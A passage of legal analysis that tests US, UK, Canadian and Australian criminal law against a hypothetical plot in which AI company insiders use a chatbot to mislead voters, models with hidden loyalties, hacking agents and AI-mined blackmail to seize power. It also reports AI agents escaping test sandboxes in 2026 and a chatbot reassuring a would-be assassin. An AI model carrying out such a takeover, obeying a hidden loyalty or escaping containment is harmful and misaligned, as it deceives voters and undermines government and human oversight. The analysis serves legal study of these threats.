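Hawaii went further and made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted, unless it carried a disclaimer. A federal judge struck that law down in January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). In September another judge found that Montana's law probably violates the First Amendment, but the order protects only one political committee and its organiser from enforcement (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

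Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains in effect during a lawsuit challenging it. In February 2026, an appeals court refused to suspend the ban because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). That ruling does not establish that the ban is constitutional.

Texas bans such deepfakes within 30 days of an election if they are intended to influence the result. In September 2026, a candidate for lieutenant governor filed a criminal complaint against her opponent, Dan Patrick, over AI-generated ads that showed her in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". His campaign called the ads an obvious parody. A complaint is only a request for prosecution, and no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over a deepfake in the November 2026 midterms. The day before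 the vote, the Justice Department announced charges against 63 people for voting-related crimes, bringing the total since Trump returned to office to 239 (Carter, 2026, *DOJ charges 63 people with voting-related crimes day before elections*).

A narrow law has a better chance of surviving in court. If the insiders faked a video of a candidate confessing to bribery, they could cite the California and Hawaii rulings, though the candidate could still sue them. Those rulings would help them much less if they faked a video of a state's chief election official announcing that the vote has moved to Wednesday, because that lie is about voting procedure.

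### Step 3 on election day

Suppose the insiders' chatbot can infer from past conversations how its users are likely to vote. On the morning of a presidential election, it tells the executive's opponents in three closely contested states that they can vote by replying to the chatbot. Mackey told essentially the same lie, but here it is sent privately to selected people by a source they may trust.

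If the executive and the two engineers planned it together, § 241 is the strongest federal charge. Their messages and the training instructions could provide the proof of agreement that was missing in Mackey's case, and the choice of recipients would show that they meant to take votes from one side. They would be guilty even if every user noticed the trick. Their best defence would be that § 241 does not cover lies. State prosecutors could add charges under their own voter suppression laws, and a president cannot pardon state crimes.

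A company does not commit conspiracy when its chatbot accidentally confuses two election dates. Even if managers know about the error and are slow to correct it, prosecutors would struggle to prove that they agreed to keep people from voting. The error would be much harder to explain as an accident if it appeared only in conversations with one party's supporters.

The lone executive in the second version could tell the same lie to millions of people without clearly committing a federal election crime. Section 241 requires a second conspirator, §§ 594 and 20511(1) require a threat or other coercion, and § 20511(2) requires false registrations or ballots. Wire fraud does not apply either, because votes are not money or property. State law might be the only basis for a charge, and the executive could target voters in states where that law is weak.

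## Which laws cover hacking, threatening or bribing officials?

A lone executive who hacks a government department or threatens to kill an official breaks federal law, while one who lies to voters may not. One person can commit most hacking, threat and bribery crimes, prosecutors rarely have to prove force, and courts hear such cases every year.

### Breaking into government computers

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030. The maximum sentence depends mostly on what intruders do once they are inside. For a first offence, the U.S. Code sets these limits:

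| Conduct | Part of § 1030 | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a non-public government computer | (a)(3) | 1 year |
| Entering a computer and obtaining information | (a)(2) | 1 year, or 5 if it furthers another crime |
| Entering a computer to carry out a fraud | (a)(4) | 5 years |
| Threatening to damage a computer or leak its data, to extort something of value | (a)(7) | 5 years |
| Obtaining restricted defence or foreign-relations information, then passing it on or keeping it | (a)(1) | 10 years |
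| Intentionally causing damage with code or commands | (a)(5)(A) | Usually 10 years; 20 for serious injury; life for a death |

Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum sentence as the completed offence. In step 2 of the worked case, the insiders enter government networks to prepare for other crimes, such as falsifying election records. They therefore face up to five years in prison as soon as they read a file.

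"Damage" in this statute covers any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, even if nothing breaks. Locking every senior Defense Department official out of their accounts would clearly count as damage, though it is probably not force. The ten-year maximum applies because the computers serve national defence.

The life sentence under § 1030 requires only recklessness about death. If the insiders cut the power knowing that hospital generators might fail, and patients died as a result, they could go to prison for life even if a court decided that the blackout was not force against the government.

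### What *Van Buren* means for insiders

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database for a man who was secretly working with the FBI. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work, so prosecutors charged him with exceeding his authorised access.

The Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the Court treated access as a gate that is either up or down. A user allowed to open Folder Y does not break the law by opening it for a bad reason, but may break it by opening Folder X, which is off limits. The dissenting judges compared computers to land, where a visitor allowed in for one purpose trespasses by entering for another.

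Using the company's own model to plan a coup is therefore not hacking. The executive has permission to use the company's computers, and a treasonable purpose does not cancel that permission. For the same reason, an engineer who plants a hidden loyalty in a model is not hacking if the engineer's job is to train that model. It would be hacking if the board had put the strongest model behind separate credentials and the engineer logged in with a colleague's password, because the engineer had no permission to access that model.

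The Supreme Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits without any technical barrier. Prosecutors have mostly stopped arguing that it can. The U.S. Department of Justice last updated its charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in May 2022. Under that policy, prosecutors will not allege that someone exceeded authorised access unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the user was unconditionally barred from the area in question. The policy gives defendants no rights, and a later attorney general could change it. While it remains in force, whether hacking law protects an AI company from its own staff depends largely on how the company configures access to its computers.

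Breaking into a Treasury server with a stolen password is a simple case, because the insiders never had permission to use it. A harder case is an engineer who maintains the company's model inside the Defense Department and has a valid login. If the engineer reads defence plans that the login gives access to, *Van Buren* probably rules out a charge of exceeding authorised access. The Congressional Research Service points to other laws that may apply, including the espionage statutes on defence information. Prosecutors could also consider 18 U.S.C. § 641, on theft of government records, which carries up to ten years in prison for property worth more than $1,000.

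*Van Buren* does not protect that engineer from a charge of causing damage, because § 1030(a)(5)(A) makes it a crime to cause damage without permission, however the offender got in. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had deleted his employer's files and backups before quitting. His job involved deleting files, but nobody had authorised him to do that damage. In 2025 a judge in Ohio sentenced a software developer, Davis Lu, to four years for planting a "kill switch" that locked out thousands of users when his employer disabled his account.

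If the insiders deliver a model with a hidden loyalty to a department and it deletes records on the executive's command, they have likewise caused damage by transmitting a program, even though the department installed it willingly. If the model only slants its advice, the damage charge is much weaker, because every file is intact and the system runs as its makers built it. Conspiracy to defraud the United States would then be the better charge.

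### When nobody told the AI to break in

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several companies' computers during tests. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its models had done something similar. Those models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had left them with a way out.

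According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the general view was that neither company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), partly because the law requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that existing law may have no clear answer. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act, and *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to the operators of AI agents.

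In a related case in August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a trial judge's order against Perplexity, an AI company. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon's site, but Perplexity let its users send the agent there anyway. In Techdirt's summary of the ruling, a person, not the AI tool, does the "accessing" under § 1030, and the difficulty is working out which person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had argued for this result, welcomed the ruling as confirming that building a web browser is not hacking (Crocker (2026), *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate*).

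This uncertainty does not help the lone executive in the second version of the worked case. An executive who orders agents into the Treasury's network has decided to break in and is the person accessing it. Claiming that the agents did more harm than expected would not help either. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers. He meant the program to get into computers without disabling them, and an appeals court upheld his conviction.

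A company whose AI agents enter a government network by accident during a badly designed test is in a much better legal position than one that breaks in deliberately, because its managers may have been careless but did not intend the intrusion.

### Sabotage

The sabotage statutes protect defence equipment and infrastructure, and a lone offender can violate them. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2155, anyone who damages defence material, premises or utilities to obstruct the national defence faces up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies.

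The executive might object that a person who hopes to command the armed forces has no wish to weaken them. A 2015 appeals court decision gives that argument some support. An 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists had cut through the fences of a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and splashed blood on a building. The court reversed their sabotage convictions because they had not meant to interfere with the country's ability to fight or defend itself, and their protest was not practically certain to do so. Their convictions for damaging federal property stood. But insiders who switch off the capital's air defences an hour before their drones arrive do intend to interfere with the nation's defence.

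Section 2156 covers people who deliberately make defence material "in a defective manner" in order to obstruct the national defence, and carries up to ten years in prison. A military AI model that secretly obeys its maker seems to fit that description, but software may not count as "material". The definition lists arms, fuel, food and timber, then adds "all other articles of whatever description". Prosecutors would rely on that last phrase, while defence lawyers would cite a 2015 appeals court ruling that "articles" in a trade statute means physical things, not digital files. If the model were built into a drone, most of that doubt would disappear.

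Section 1362 makes interfering with government or military communications punishable by up to ten years in prison. Section 1366 sets a maximum of 20 years, or life if someone dies, for damage to an energy facility that is serious or significantly interrupts its operation. Because Section 1366 also protects private power companies, the insiders could not escape it by arguing that their target was not the government, an argument they could make against a sedition charge.

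### Threats of violence

Under 18 U.S.C. § 372, two or more people commit a crime if they conspire to use "force, intimidation, or threat" to prevent a federal officer from taking office or doing their duties. The statute also covers plots to drive officers from their place of work or to injure them or their property because of their duties. The maximum prison sentence is six years.

Section 372 therefore suits the bluff with unloaded drones, because a court that found no force would still have little trouble finding intimidation.

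Special Counsel Jack Smith considered charging Donald Trump under § 372 but decided against it. Smith had strong evidence that Trump and his co-conspirators had agreed to deceive the government, that Trump could foresee the violence of January 6, and that the group exploited it. But he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had specifically agreed to threaten officers with force or intimidation. An engineer in the worked case who helps to forge results, and merely expects that somebody will threaten an official, could avoid a § 372 conviction for the same reason.

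Juries have taken the need for an agreement seriously. In 2016 armed men occupied a federal wildlife refuge in Oregon for 41 days, and its staff stayed away. A jury acquitted the leader, Ammon Bundy, and six others. One juror said afterwards that prosecutors had failed to prove the conspiracy. A second jury convicted two other occupiers the next year. § 372 gave prosecutors a fallback at the first Oath Keepers trial, where jurors acquitted Jessica Watkins and Kenneth Harrelson of seditious conspiracy but convicted them under this section. The case later collapsed with the others.

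Section 115 of title 18 can apply to a person acting alone. It punishes anyone who threatens to assault, kidnap or murder a federal official, or a member of the official's immediate family, in order to interfere with the official's duties or take revenge for them. The maximum sentence is ten years, or six if the threat is only of assault. Suppose the executive's AI system sends a cabinet secretary a faked video of her daughter tied to a chair, with a message that the girl will die unless the secretary resigns. The executive is guilty even though the daughter is safe, because the threat itself is the crime. Section 115 does not cover threats against a local official such as a county clerk, but § 875(c) covers threats to kidnap or injure anyone if the message crosses state lines, with a maximum sentence of five years.

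### Blackmail and the gap *Sekhar* left

The insiders may find secrets more useful than violence. An AI system could search stolen emails, location records and years of chatbot conversations for something damaging about every member of Congress. A search like that once required a secret police force. Federal law is weak against an executive who uses that material to demand a vote instead of money.

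The federal blackmail statute, 18 U.S.C. § 873, covers only demands for money or another "valuable thing" backed by a threat to report a violation of federal law. It could cover a threat to reveal a senator's tax fraud, but not a threat to reveal an affair. The maximum sentence is one year in prison.

The Hobbs Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1951, punishes extortion that affects commerce with up to 20 years in prison. It defines extortion as obtaining property from someone, with their consent, through the wrongful use of force, violence or fear. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what "obtaining property" means when the victim is an official.

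Giridhar Sekhar was a managing partner of an investment firm that wanted money from New York State's pension fund. The state comptroller chose the fund's investments, and the comptroller's general counsel advised against the deal. The general counsel then received anonymous emails threatening to tell his wife, government officials and the press about an alleged affair unless he changed his recommendation. Investigators traced some of the emails to Sekhar's home computer.

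A jury convicted Sekhar of attempted extortion. The jurors found that the property he had tried to obtain was the lawyer's recommendation, rather than the investment itself. All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six of them, explained that an extortionist must acquire something that can pass from one person to another. Sekhar wanted to force the lawyer to give different advice, which is coercion, rather than to acquire the lawyer's right to give advice.

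Scalia also relied on the statute's history. Congress had copied the Hobbs Act's definition of extortion almost word for word from a New York code that punished extortion as a felony and coercion as a misdemeanour. Congress left out the coercion offence, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to read it into the Act.

An executive who threatens to publish a senator's private messages unless the senator supports an emergency law is not guilty of extortion under the Hobbs Act, because a vote in Congress, like a lawyer's advice, is not transferable. The same problem arises under § 1030(a)(7), which requires an intent to extort "money or other thing of value", and § 875(d), which covers threats to a victim's reputation. In *Sekhar* both sides accepted that the Hobbs Act's definition of extortion also applied to § 875(d). The Court gave no opinion on whether they were right, so prosecutors could still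 argue for a wider reading of § 875(d), but its maximum sentence is only two years.

Whether a threat counts as extortion depends on what is demanded. If the executive uses the same secret to make a procurement official sign a contract that pays the company $50 million, the company obtains the government's money. The Court suggested in a footnote that threatening an organisation's agent to obtain the organisation's funds may well be extortion. A demand for the password to a payment system is a closer case, but a password can at least be handed over and used.

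Other federal charges cover parts of the gap:

- Section 372 might apply if at least two people agreed on the threat. The defence would argue that "threat", next to "force" and "intimidation", means a threat of physical harm. Prosecutors could answer that the section also protects officers' property, so Congress was thinking of more than bodily harm.
- Section 1505 punishes threats meant to obstruct a pending agency proceeding or a congressional investigation by up to five years. An ordinary vote on a bill is neither.
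- Section 1030 applies if the insiders hacked the senator's phone to find the secret, whatever they asked for afterwards.

None of these laws clearly covers an executive who acts alone and finds the secret in the company's own chat logs. The company holds those logs lawfully, and under *Van Buren*, reading them for a bad reason is not hacking.

State and local laws cover coercion of officials better than federal law does. The District of Columbia's blackmail statute covers threats to expose a secret in order to make someone "do or refrain from doing any act", and carries up to five years in prison. It would cover such a threat against a senator in Washington. New York now treats coercion as a felony when it makes a public servant violate their duty. Congress could close the federal gap with a short coercion statute limited to threats against officials over their official decisions.

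### Bribes

Under 18 U.S.C. § 201, anyone who corruptly offers a federal official something of value to influence an official act faces up to 15 years in prison, and the court may bar them from federal office. Making the offer is a crime even if the official refuses it. Both a cabinet post after the takeover and private use of the company's best model would count as something of value.

The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "official act" in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Virginia governor Bob McDonnell and his wife had accepted about $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his food supplement. The governor arranged meetings and hosted an event for him. The Court held unanimously that an official act is a formal exercise of government power, or pressure on another official to exercise it, and that setting up a meeting is not enough by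 itself. A year later a judge threw out most of the counts against William Jefferson, a former congressman serving 13 years for bribery, and he went free after about five and a half years.

If the executive pays a general's aide to arrange a dinner with the defence secretary, *McDonnell* probably protects them both from a bribery conviction. Paying a procurement officer to approve the disloyal model is clearly bribery. Paying a network administrator to leave a server unlocked is too, because § 201 separately covers bribes to make officials violate their duty, and the term "official act" does not appear in that part.

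State and local officials come under a different law, 18 U.S.C. § 666, if their government receives more than $10,000 a year in federal money. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that § 666 covers bribes but not gratuities, which are rewards for something already done. James Snyder, the mayor of Portage, Indiana, took $13,000 from a truck dealer after the city bought about $1.1 million worth of trucks from it. An executive who gives a county clerk $50,000 as thanks for certifying false vote totals does not violate § 666 unless they agreed on the payment beforehand. The same gift to a federal official is a crime under § 201(c), punishable by up to two years in prison.

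*Snyder* therefore makes it harder to convict plotters who never spell out a deal. But a jury can infer an agreement from conduct, and an official who risks prison to help a stranger usually expects something in return.

### Terrorism without a terrorism charge

Nobody can be convicted of domestic terrorism as such under federal law, though many people would call the worked case terrorism. 18 U.S.C. § 2331(5) defines domestic terrorism as crimes that are dangerous to human life, take place mainly in the United States, and appear intended to coerce civilians, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect government conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. As Rozenshtein explains, this definition gives investigators powers but creates no offence.

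Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could rewrite the seditious conspiracy statute around this definition, and notes that it would then have to decide whether to cover people who act alone. If it did cover them, the statute would apply to a lone executive who attacks with drones, but not to one who quietly locks the Treasury's accounts, because that puts nobody's life in danger.

A separate definition, the "federal crime of terrorism" in § 2332b(g)(5), matters more at sentencing. The offender must have committed a crime on a long list and calculated it to influence the government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against the government. The crime need not have endangered life. The list includes killing federal officers, damaging federal property, sabotage under § 2155 and attacks on energy facilities. It also includes two computer crimes under § 1030: obtaining restricted defence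 information, and intentionally damaging a computer with code in a way that causes more than financial loss, for example by injuring someone or disabling a national security computer.

If a crime involved or was meant to promote a federal crime of terrorism, the federal sentencing guidelines steeply raise the recommended sentence and treat a first offender like someone with a long criminal record. The recommended sentence is at least 17 and a half years, before any reduction for pleading guilty. Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, but they cannot exceed the statutory maximum for the crimes the defendant was convicted of.

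Seditious conspiracy is not on the list, but destroying federal property is, and the Proud Boys' leaders had helped to tear down a metal fence on January 6. Judge Timothy Kelly therefore applied the increase, but he gave shorter terms than the guidelines recommended because he thought the increase overstated what they had done. Judge Amit Mehta had no listed crime to rely on when he sentenced the Oath Keepers' founder, Stewart Rhodes, so he used a comment in the guidelines that allowed a longer sentence for similar conduct outside the list.

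Whether the increase applies to the insiders would depend largely on whether they made a demand. It applies if they disable the Pentagon's network and announce that it will stay down until the president resigns, because they are coercing the government. Secretly altering records that nobody checks could do more lasting harm, but it fits the definition badly because it deceives the government rather than coercing it.

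### Sentences in practice

By the Justice Department's count, courts had convicted about 1,270 people over the attack on the Capitol by January 2025. About 1,000 of them had pleaded guilty, roughly two-thirds of those to misdemeanours. Prosecutors had charged about 600 people with assaulting or obstructing officers, and only 18 with seditious conspiracy.

Ordinary charges can also bring long prison terms. The Congressional Research Service gives the maximum for assaulting a federal officer under 18 U.S.C. § 111 as one year for simple assault, eight years for assault with physical contact, and 20 years if the attacker uses a dangerous weapon or injures the officer. David Dempsey, a January 6 rioter who attacked police with poles and pepper spray, pleaded guilty to two such assaults. He was sentenced to 20 years, two more than Stewart Rhodes, who was convicted of seditious conspiracy, but Trump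 later pardoned Dempsey.

Hackers usually receive much less, partly because the guidelines tie their sentences to financial loss. Morris got probation. Nickolas Sharp, an engineer who stole his employer's data and demanded nearly $2 million while posing as an anonymous hacker, got six years in 2023. A man who called a congresswoman's office and threatened to shoot her got a year and a day in 2020, for the threat and for illegal gun possession. Attacks on infrastructure are punished more severely. Brandon Russell, a neo-Nazi leader who plotted to knock out Baltimore's power grid, got 20 years in 2025, although the attack never happened.

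These examples are a poor guide to steps 2 and 3 of the worked case, since none of the hackers was trying to take over a government. If a jury convicted the executive of four crimes, the maximum terms would add up to 31 years, compared with 20 for seditious conspiracy: reading Defense Department files (five years), disabling its network (ten), conspiring with the engineers to intimidate officials (six) and threatening to kill one of them (ten). If the terrorism increase applied, the guidelines would call for consecutive terms as far as necessary to reach the recommended total. An engineer who wrote the intrusion code but knew nothing of the threats would face only the first two counts. The executive who acts alone would avoid only the conspiracy count and could still receive 25 years.

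## How would the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia charge it?

The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia all have old treason laws that centre on war or force, and newer laws on terrorism and computers that require neither. Conduct must endanger human life to count as domestic terrorism under US federal law, but in these three countries seriously disrupting an electronic system can be enough. The comparison here assumes that the worked case happens in each country, with local citizens as the insiders and the national parliament as the drones' target.

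### British treason law

The *Treason Act 1351*, still in force, makes it treason to plan the monarch's death, levy war against the monarch in the realm, or help the monarch's enemies. The penalty was death until 1998 and is now life imprisonment.

The drone attack would be levying war. According to Lobban's history of treason, *The Travels of Treason*, English judges extended that phrase to any general armed attack on royal authority. A rising to close every dissenting chapel in the country counted as levying war, but weavers who armed themselves to smash the looms of cheaper competitors did not commit treason, because their quarrel was private. An attack on Parliament would not be a private quarrel, but merely agreeing to levy war is not treason under the 1351 Act.

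A second statute, known as the Treason Felony Act 1848 (the official text is headed *Treason Felony Act 1847*), covers the planning. It applies to anyone who intends to depose the monarch, or to levy war in order to change government policy or overawe Parliament, and who shows that intention in writing or by an act. In 1868 a judge held that plotting is a sufficient act. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The Act applies to "any Person", so, unlike the American law of seditious conspiracy, it could reach an executive who acts alone.

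This Victorian statute would probably not cover a plot without drones. Its offences all involve levying war, except for deposing the monarch and encouraging a foreign invasion. Insiders who secretly controlled the ministers would not need to remove the king. Prosecutors could argue that the insiders had deposed him in substance, but a modern judge would be unlikely to stretch the statute that far.

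Both Acts have fallen out of use. The last person convicted under the 1351 Act was William Joyce, who broadcast for Nazi Germany, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*. In 2003 Lord Steyn, one of the country's most senior judges, called the 1848 Act "a relic of a bygone age". Lobban found that a Belfast court convicted eight men under the 1848 Act in 1954, and that prosecutors in London charged three Irishmen under it in 1973 before settling for lesser offences. A case summary by LCCSA (2003), a London solicitors' association, is therefore wrong to put the last prosecution under the relevant section in 1883.

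The UK government considered modernising treason law but left the reform out of its 2022 National Security Bill because it would have taken too long, as Botsford (2022) reports in *UK considers reform of treason law*. Jonathan Hall, the official reviewer of terrorism legislation until November 2026, had warned that treason trials can give defendants a special status. Prosecutors in the worked case would have the same reason to prefer another charge.

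### The man with the crossbow

British prosecutors have used the Treason Act 1842 more than any other treason statute in recent years. It is a minor statute that punishes attempts to injure or alarm the monarch, with a maximum sentence of seven years. In 1981 Marcus Sarjeant received five years under it for firing blanks at the Queen.

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. Three weeks earlier he had created a companion called Sarai on Replika, a chatbot app. He told it he was an assassin and asked whether it thought he was mad, and it said it did not. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him.

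But the chatbot had also told Chail that his purpose was to live, and he told the police this was why he surrendered. In the sentencing remarks in *R v Chail*, Mr Justice Hilliard (2023) accepted that Chail was psychotic by the day of the offence and believed he was talking to an angel through the app. The judge also found that Chail had conceived the killing earlier that year, before he became ill. The chatbot was therefore relevant as evidence of Chail's state of mind, and his responsibility remained "significant".

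Chail had pleaded guilty to three offences and received nine years in total, beginning in a secure hospital. The treason offence accounted for 44 months of that, and his threats to kill for 48. In the worked case, the 1842 Act would matter only if the drones endangered the king in person, for instance by attacking Parliament on the day he opens it.

### Why the National Security Act may not apply

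Section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023* seems at first to fit the worked case well. It punishes sabotage with up to life in prison and covers damage to electronic systems and information. Damage includes a temporary loss of access, so locking Treasury officials out of their accounts would qualify.

The difficulty is the "foreign power condition", which requires prosecutors to prove either that the defendant acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knew or should have known it, or that the defendant intended to benefit one. The Act's offence of foreign interference, which carries up to 14 years, has the same requirement. Section 32 of the *National Security Act 2023* defines foreign powers as foreign heads of state, governments, public authorities and governing parties. Technology companies are not on the list, and a plot by British insiders for their own benefit would not meet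 the condition. The UK government chose this limit because it wanted an offence that reflected the seriousness of sabotage linked to a foreign state.

The condition is easy to meet once a foreign state is involved. It covers money a foreign power provides for the purpose, collaboration with a foreign power, and indirect links through companies. It might also cover an executive who had already seized power in the United States and then used the same systems against the United Kingdom, because the Act's definition of a government includes anyone "exercising the functions of a government".

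Courts have passed long sentences where the link exists. Dylan Earl organised an arson attack for Russia's Wagner Group on a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. He admitted arson and an offence under the 2023 Act. His sentences came to 23 years, including 17 in prison, according to a legal blog (obiterj, 2025, *Criminal damage aimed at impairing the delivery of aid to Ukraine*).

### Hacking that causes serious damage

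Section 3ZA of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has no such condition. Prosecutors must prove four things:

1. The defendant did an unauthorised act in relation to a computer.
2. The defendant knew that it was unauthorised.
3. The act caused, or created a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security.
4. The defendant intended that damage or was reckless about it.

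The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or seriously risks death, injury or serious damage to national security. Prosecutors do not have to prove force, a political aim or an agreement. The lone executive in the second version could therefore face a life sentence for shutting down the Defence Ministry's network. "Doing an act" includes causing one to be done, so the section could cover an executive who orders AI agents to do it. It also applies to a defendant in California if the computer is in Britain.

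An act is unauthorised unless the person who does it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide on that act, or has consent from someone who is. An engineer with a valid login to a ministry's system therefore still needs consent for what they do there. This makes the test better for catching insiders than the American one, under which a valid login often defeats a charge of unauthorised access. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, and the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email did not cover messages meant to swamp its server. By the same reasoning, a ministry that agrees to install a model has not agreed to let it delete records on the executive's command.

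Training the model on the company's own machines is authorised, so step 1 is not a section 3ZA offence by itself. But section 3A makes it a crime to make or adapt any "article", including a program, intending someone to use it to commit a section 3ZA offence. Building a disloyal model in order to wreck a government network would fit that description even before anyone installed it, though the maximum sentence is only two years.

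Prosecutors have rarely used section 3ZA. In July 2026 a London court sentenced Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair for hacking Transport for London. The attack disabled more than 140 systems and cost £29 million, though the trains and buses kept running. The CPS's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each* describes them as probably the first hackers successfully prosecuted under the section, while the National Crime Agency calls the case the second prosecution of its kind.

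Flowers and Jubair each received five and a half years. The judge had no sentencing guideline or appeal ruling to follow, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair Sentencing Remarks* (2026). He started at six years because the two had been reckless rather than intent on serious damage, and he made allowance for their youth. Flowers had just turned 17 at the time of the attack. An adult executive who meant to bring down the government could expect a much longer sentence.

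### Preparing terrorism, and deceiving voters

British law defines terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000 but has no offence by that name. Other provisions use the definition, and the most important for a plot is section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which makes it a crime to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism while intending to commit it or help someone else commit it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. One person acting alone can be guilty, and the preparation can fall well short of an attempt.

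Courts use this offence regularly, including for plots against politicians. In 2018 a man who had planned to bomb his way into Downing Street and kill the prime minister was sentenced to life with a minimum of 30 years. Jack Renshaw, a neo-Nazi who bought a machete to kill a member of Parliament, was sentenced to life with a minimum of 20 years in 2019. In the worked case, buying the drones would be enough if the planned attack met the definition of terrorism.

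The election offence of *Undue influence* (2024) applies to step 3. It covers threats of violence, financial loss or damage to someone's reputation that are meant to affect how or whether people vote. It also covers any act "designed to deceive a person in relation to the administration of an election". A chatbot that tells opponents the wrong polling day clearly fits that wording, and the executive can be guilty without an accomplice. Both points are uncertain under the American federal statutes.

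The offence carries a light penalty of at most a year in prison, although an offender is also barred from the House of Commons for five years. According to the College of Policing's *Investigating electoral malpractice*, prosecutors normally have one year from the offence to begin a case, and never more than two. If investigators found the chatbot's instructions three years after the election, it would be too late to bring this charge.

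The best-known finding of undue influence came from a civil election court. In 2015 it removed the mayor of Tower Hamlets, in east London, partly because clerics had told Muslim voters they had a religious duty to support him.

### Canada

Canadian treason law is more modern and fits the worked case more closely. Section 46 of the Criminal Code makes it treason to use "force or violence" to overthrow the federal government or a provincial one. The maximum sentence is life in prison. It is also treason to conspire to do so, or to form the intention and show it by an overt act, so a lone executive arrested the day before the attack could be guilty. Levying war against Canada, or preparing to, is high treason and carries a mandatory life sentence.

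Canada requires less evidence for a treason conviction than the United States does. A court may not convict on one witness's testimony unless other evidence implicating the accused corroborates it, so one engineer's testimony and the company's server logs could be enough. Prosecutors must bring a charge of treason by force within three years of the alleged offence.

The Code lists force and violence separately, which might suggest that force can mean less than violence. This wording would give the "administrative force" argument proposed in the *Manitoba Law Journal* article a slightly better chance in a Canadian court than in an American one. But no Canadian judge appears to have accepted the argument, and a plot that relied only on locking accounts would probably not be treason in Canada either.

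Section 51 of Canada's Criminal Code sets a maximum of 14 years in prison for an "act of violence" meant to intimidate Parliament or a provincial legislature. That fits drones that fire on the building to frighten its members. Armed drones that only hover outside fit less well, because hovering is a threat of violence and the section does not mention threats.

Canadian prosecutors could charge the break-ins as unauthorised use of a computer (section 342.1) or mischief to computer data (section 430). Each carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life for mischief that endangers life. In 2024 Parliament added an offence, also carrying up to ten years, of disabling essential infrastructure, including government systems, with intent to endanger the country's safety, security or defence. Unlike Britain's sabotage offence, it does not require the involvement of a foreign power.

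Canadian election law has a precedent for step 3. During the 2011 federal election, thousands of voters in Guelph, Ontario, received automated calls, supposedly from the election authority, that sent them to the wrong polling station. A court convicted one campaign worker, Michael Sona, of trying to prevent people from voting and sentenced him to nine months in jail. Prosecutors did not need to prove a conspiracy. Since 2018, hacking a computer to affect the result of a federal election has been a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

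Canada's best-known treason case is that of Louis Riel, who led an armed resistance in the north-west in 1885. The government hanged him that year after a conviction under England's Treason Act of 1351. Modern prosecutors choose other charges. Members of the "Toronto 18", arrested in 2006, had talked of storming Parliament and beheading the prime minister. They faced terrorism charges, and one of the leaders received a life sentence for a related bomb plot. In 2020, Corey Hurren, an army reservist, rammed the gates of the estate where the prime minister was living and went in with loaded guns. He received six years for weapons offences and mischief.

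### Australia

The central offence in Australia's Criminal Code is treachery. Section 80.1AC punishes anyone who uses force or violence intending to overthrow the Constitution or a federal, state or territory government. A person acting alone can commit it, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Using drones to attack Parliament House with that intent would be treachery, but forging records would not, because it involves no force or violence.

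Australia's sabotage offences, which Parliament rewrote in 2018, go further than those of the other two countries. Someone who damages public infrastructure intending to harm national security faces up to 20 years in prison even without a foreign connection, and up to 25 if acting for a foreign government or similar body. Public infrastructure includes the federal government's own electronic systems.

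Section 82.7 is the closest any of the three countries has to a law against hidden loyalties. It sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for leaving software in public infrastructure vulnerable to misuse, impairment or unauthorised access, with intent to harm national security. A model that a ministry relies on and that secretly obeys the executive is open to misuse from the day it is installed, so prosecutors could charge the insiders even if the executive had never given the model an order.

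The executive's main defence would be that they intended to run the country well, not to harm its security. If the plan included drones, prosecutors could answer that the Code's definition of national security includes protecting the country from political violence. That answer would be weaker if the plan relied on deceit alone.

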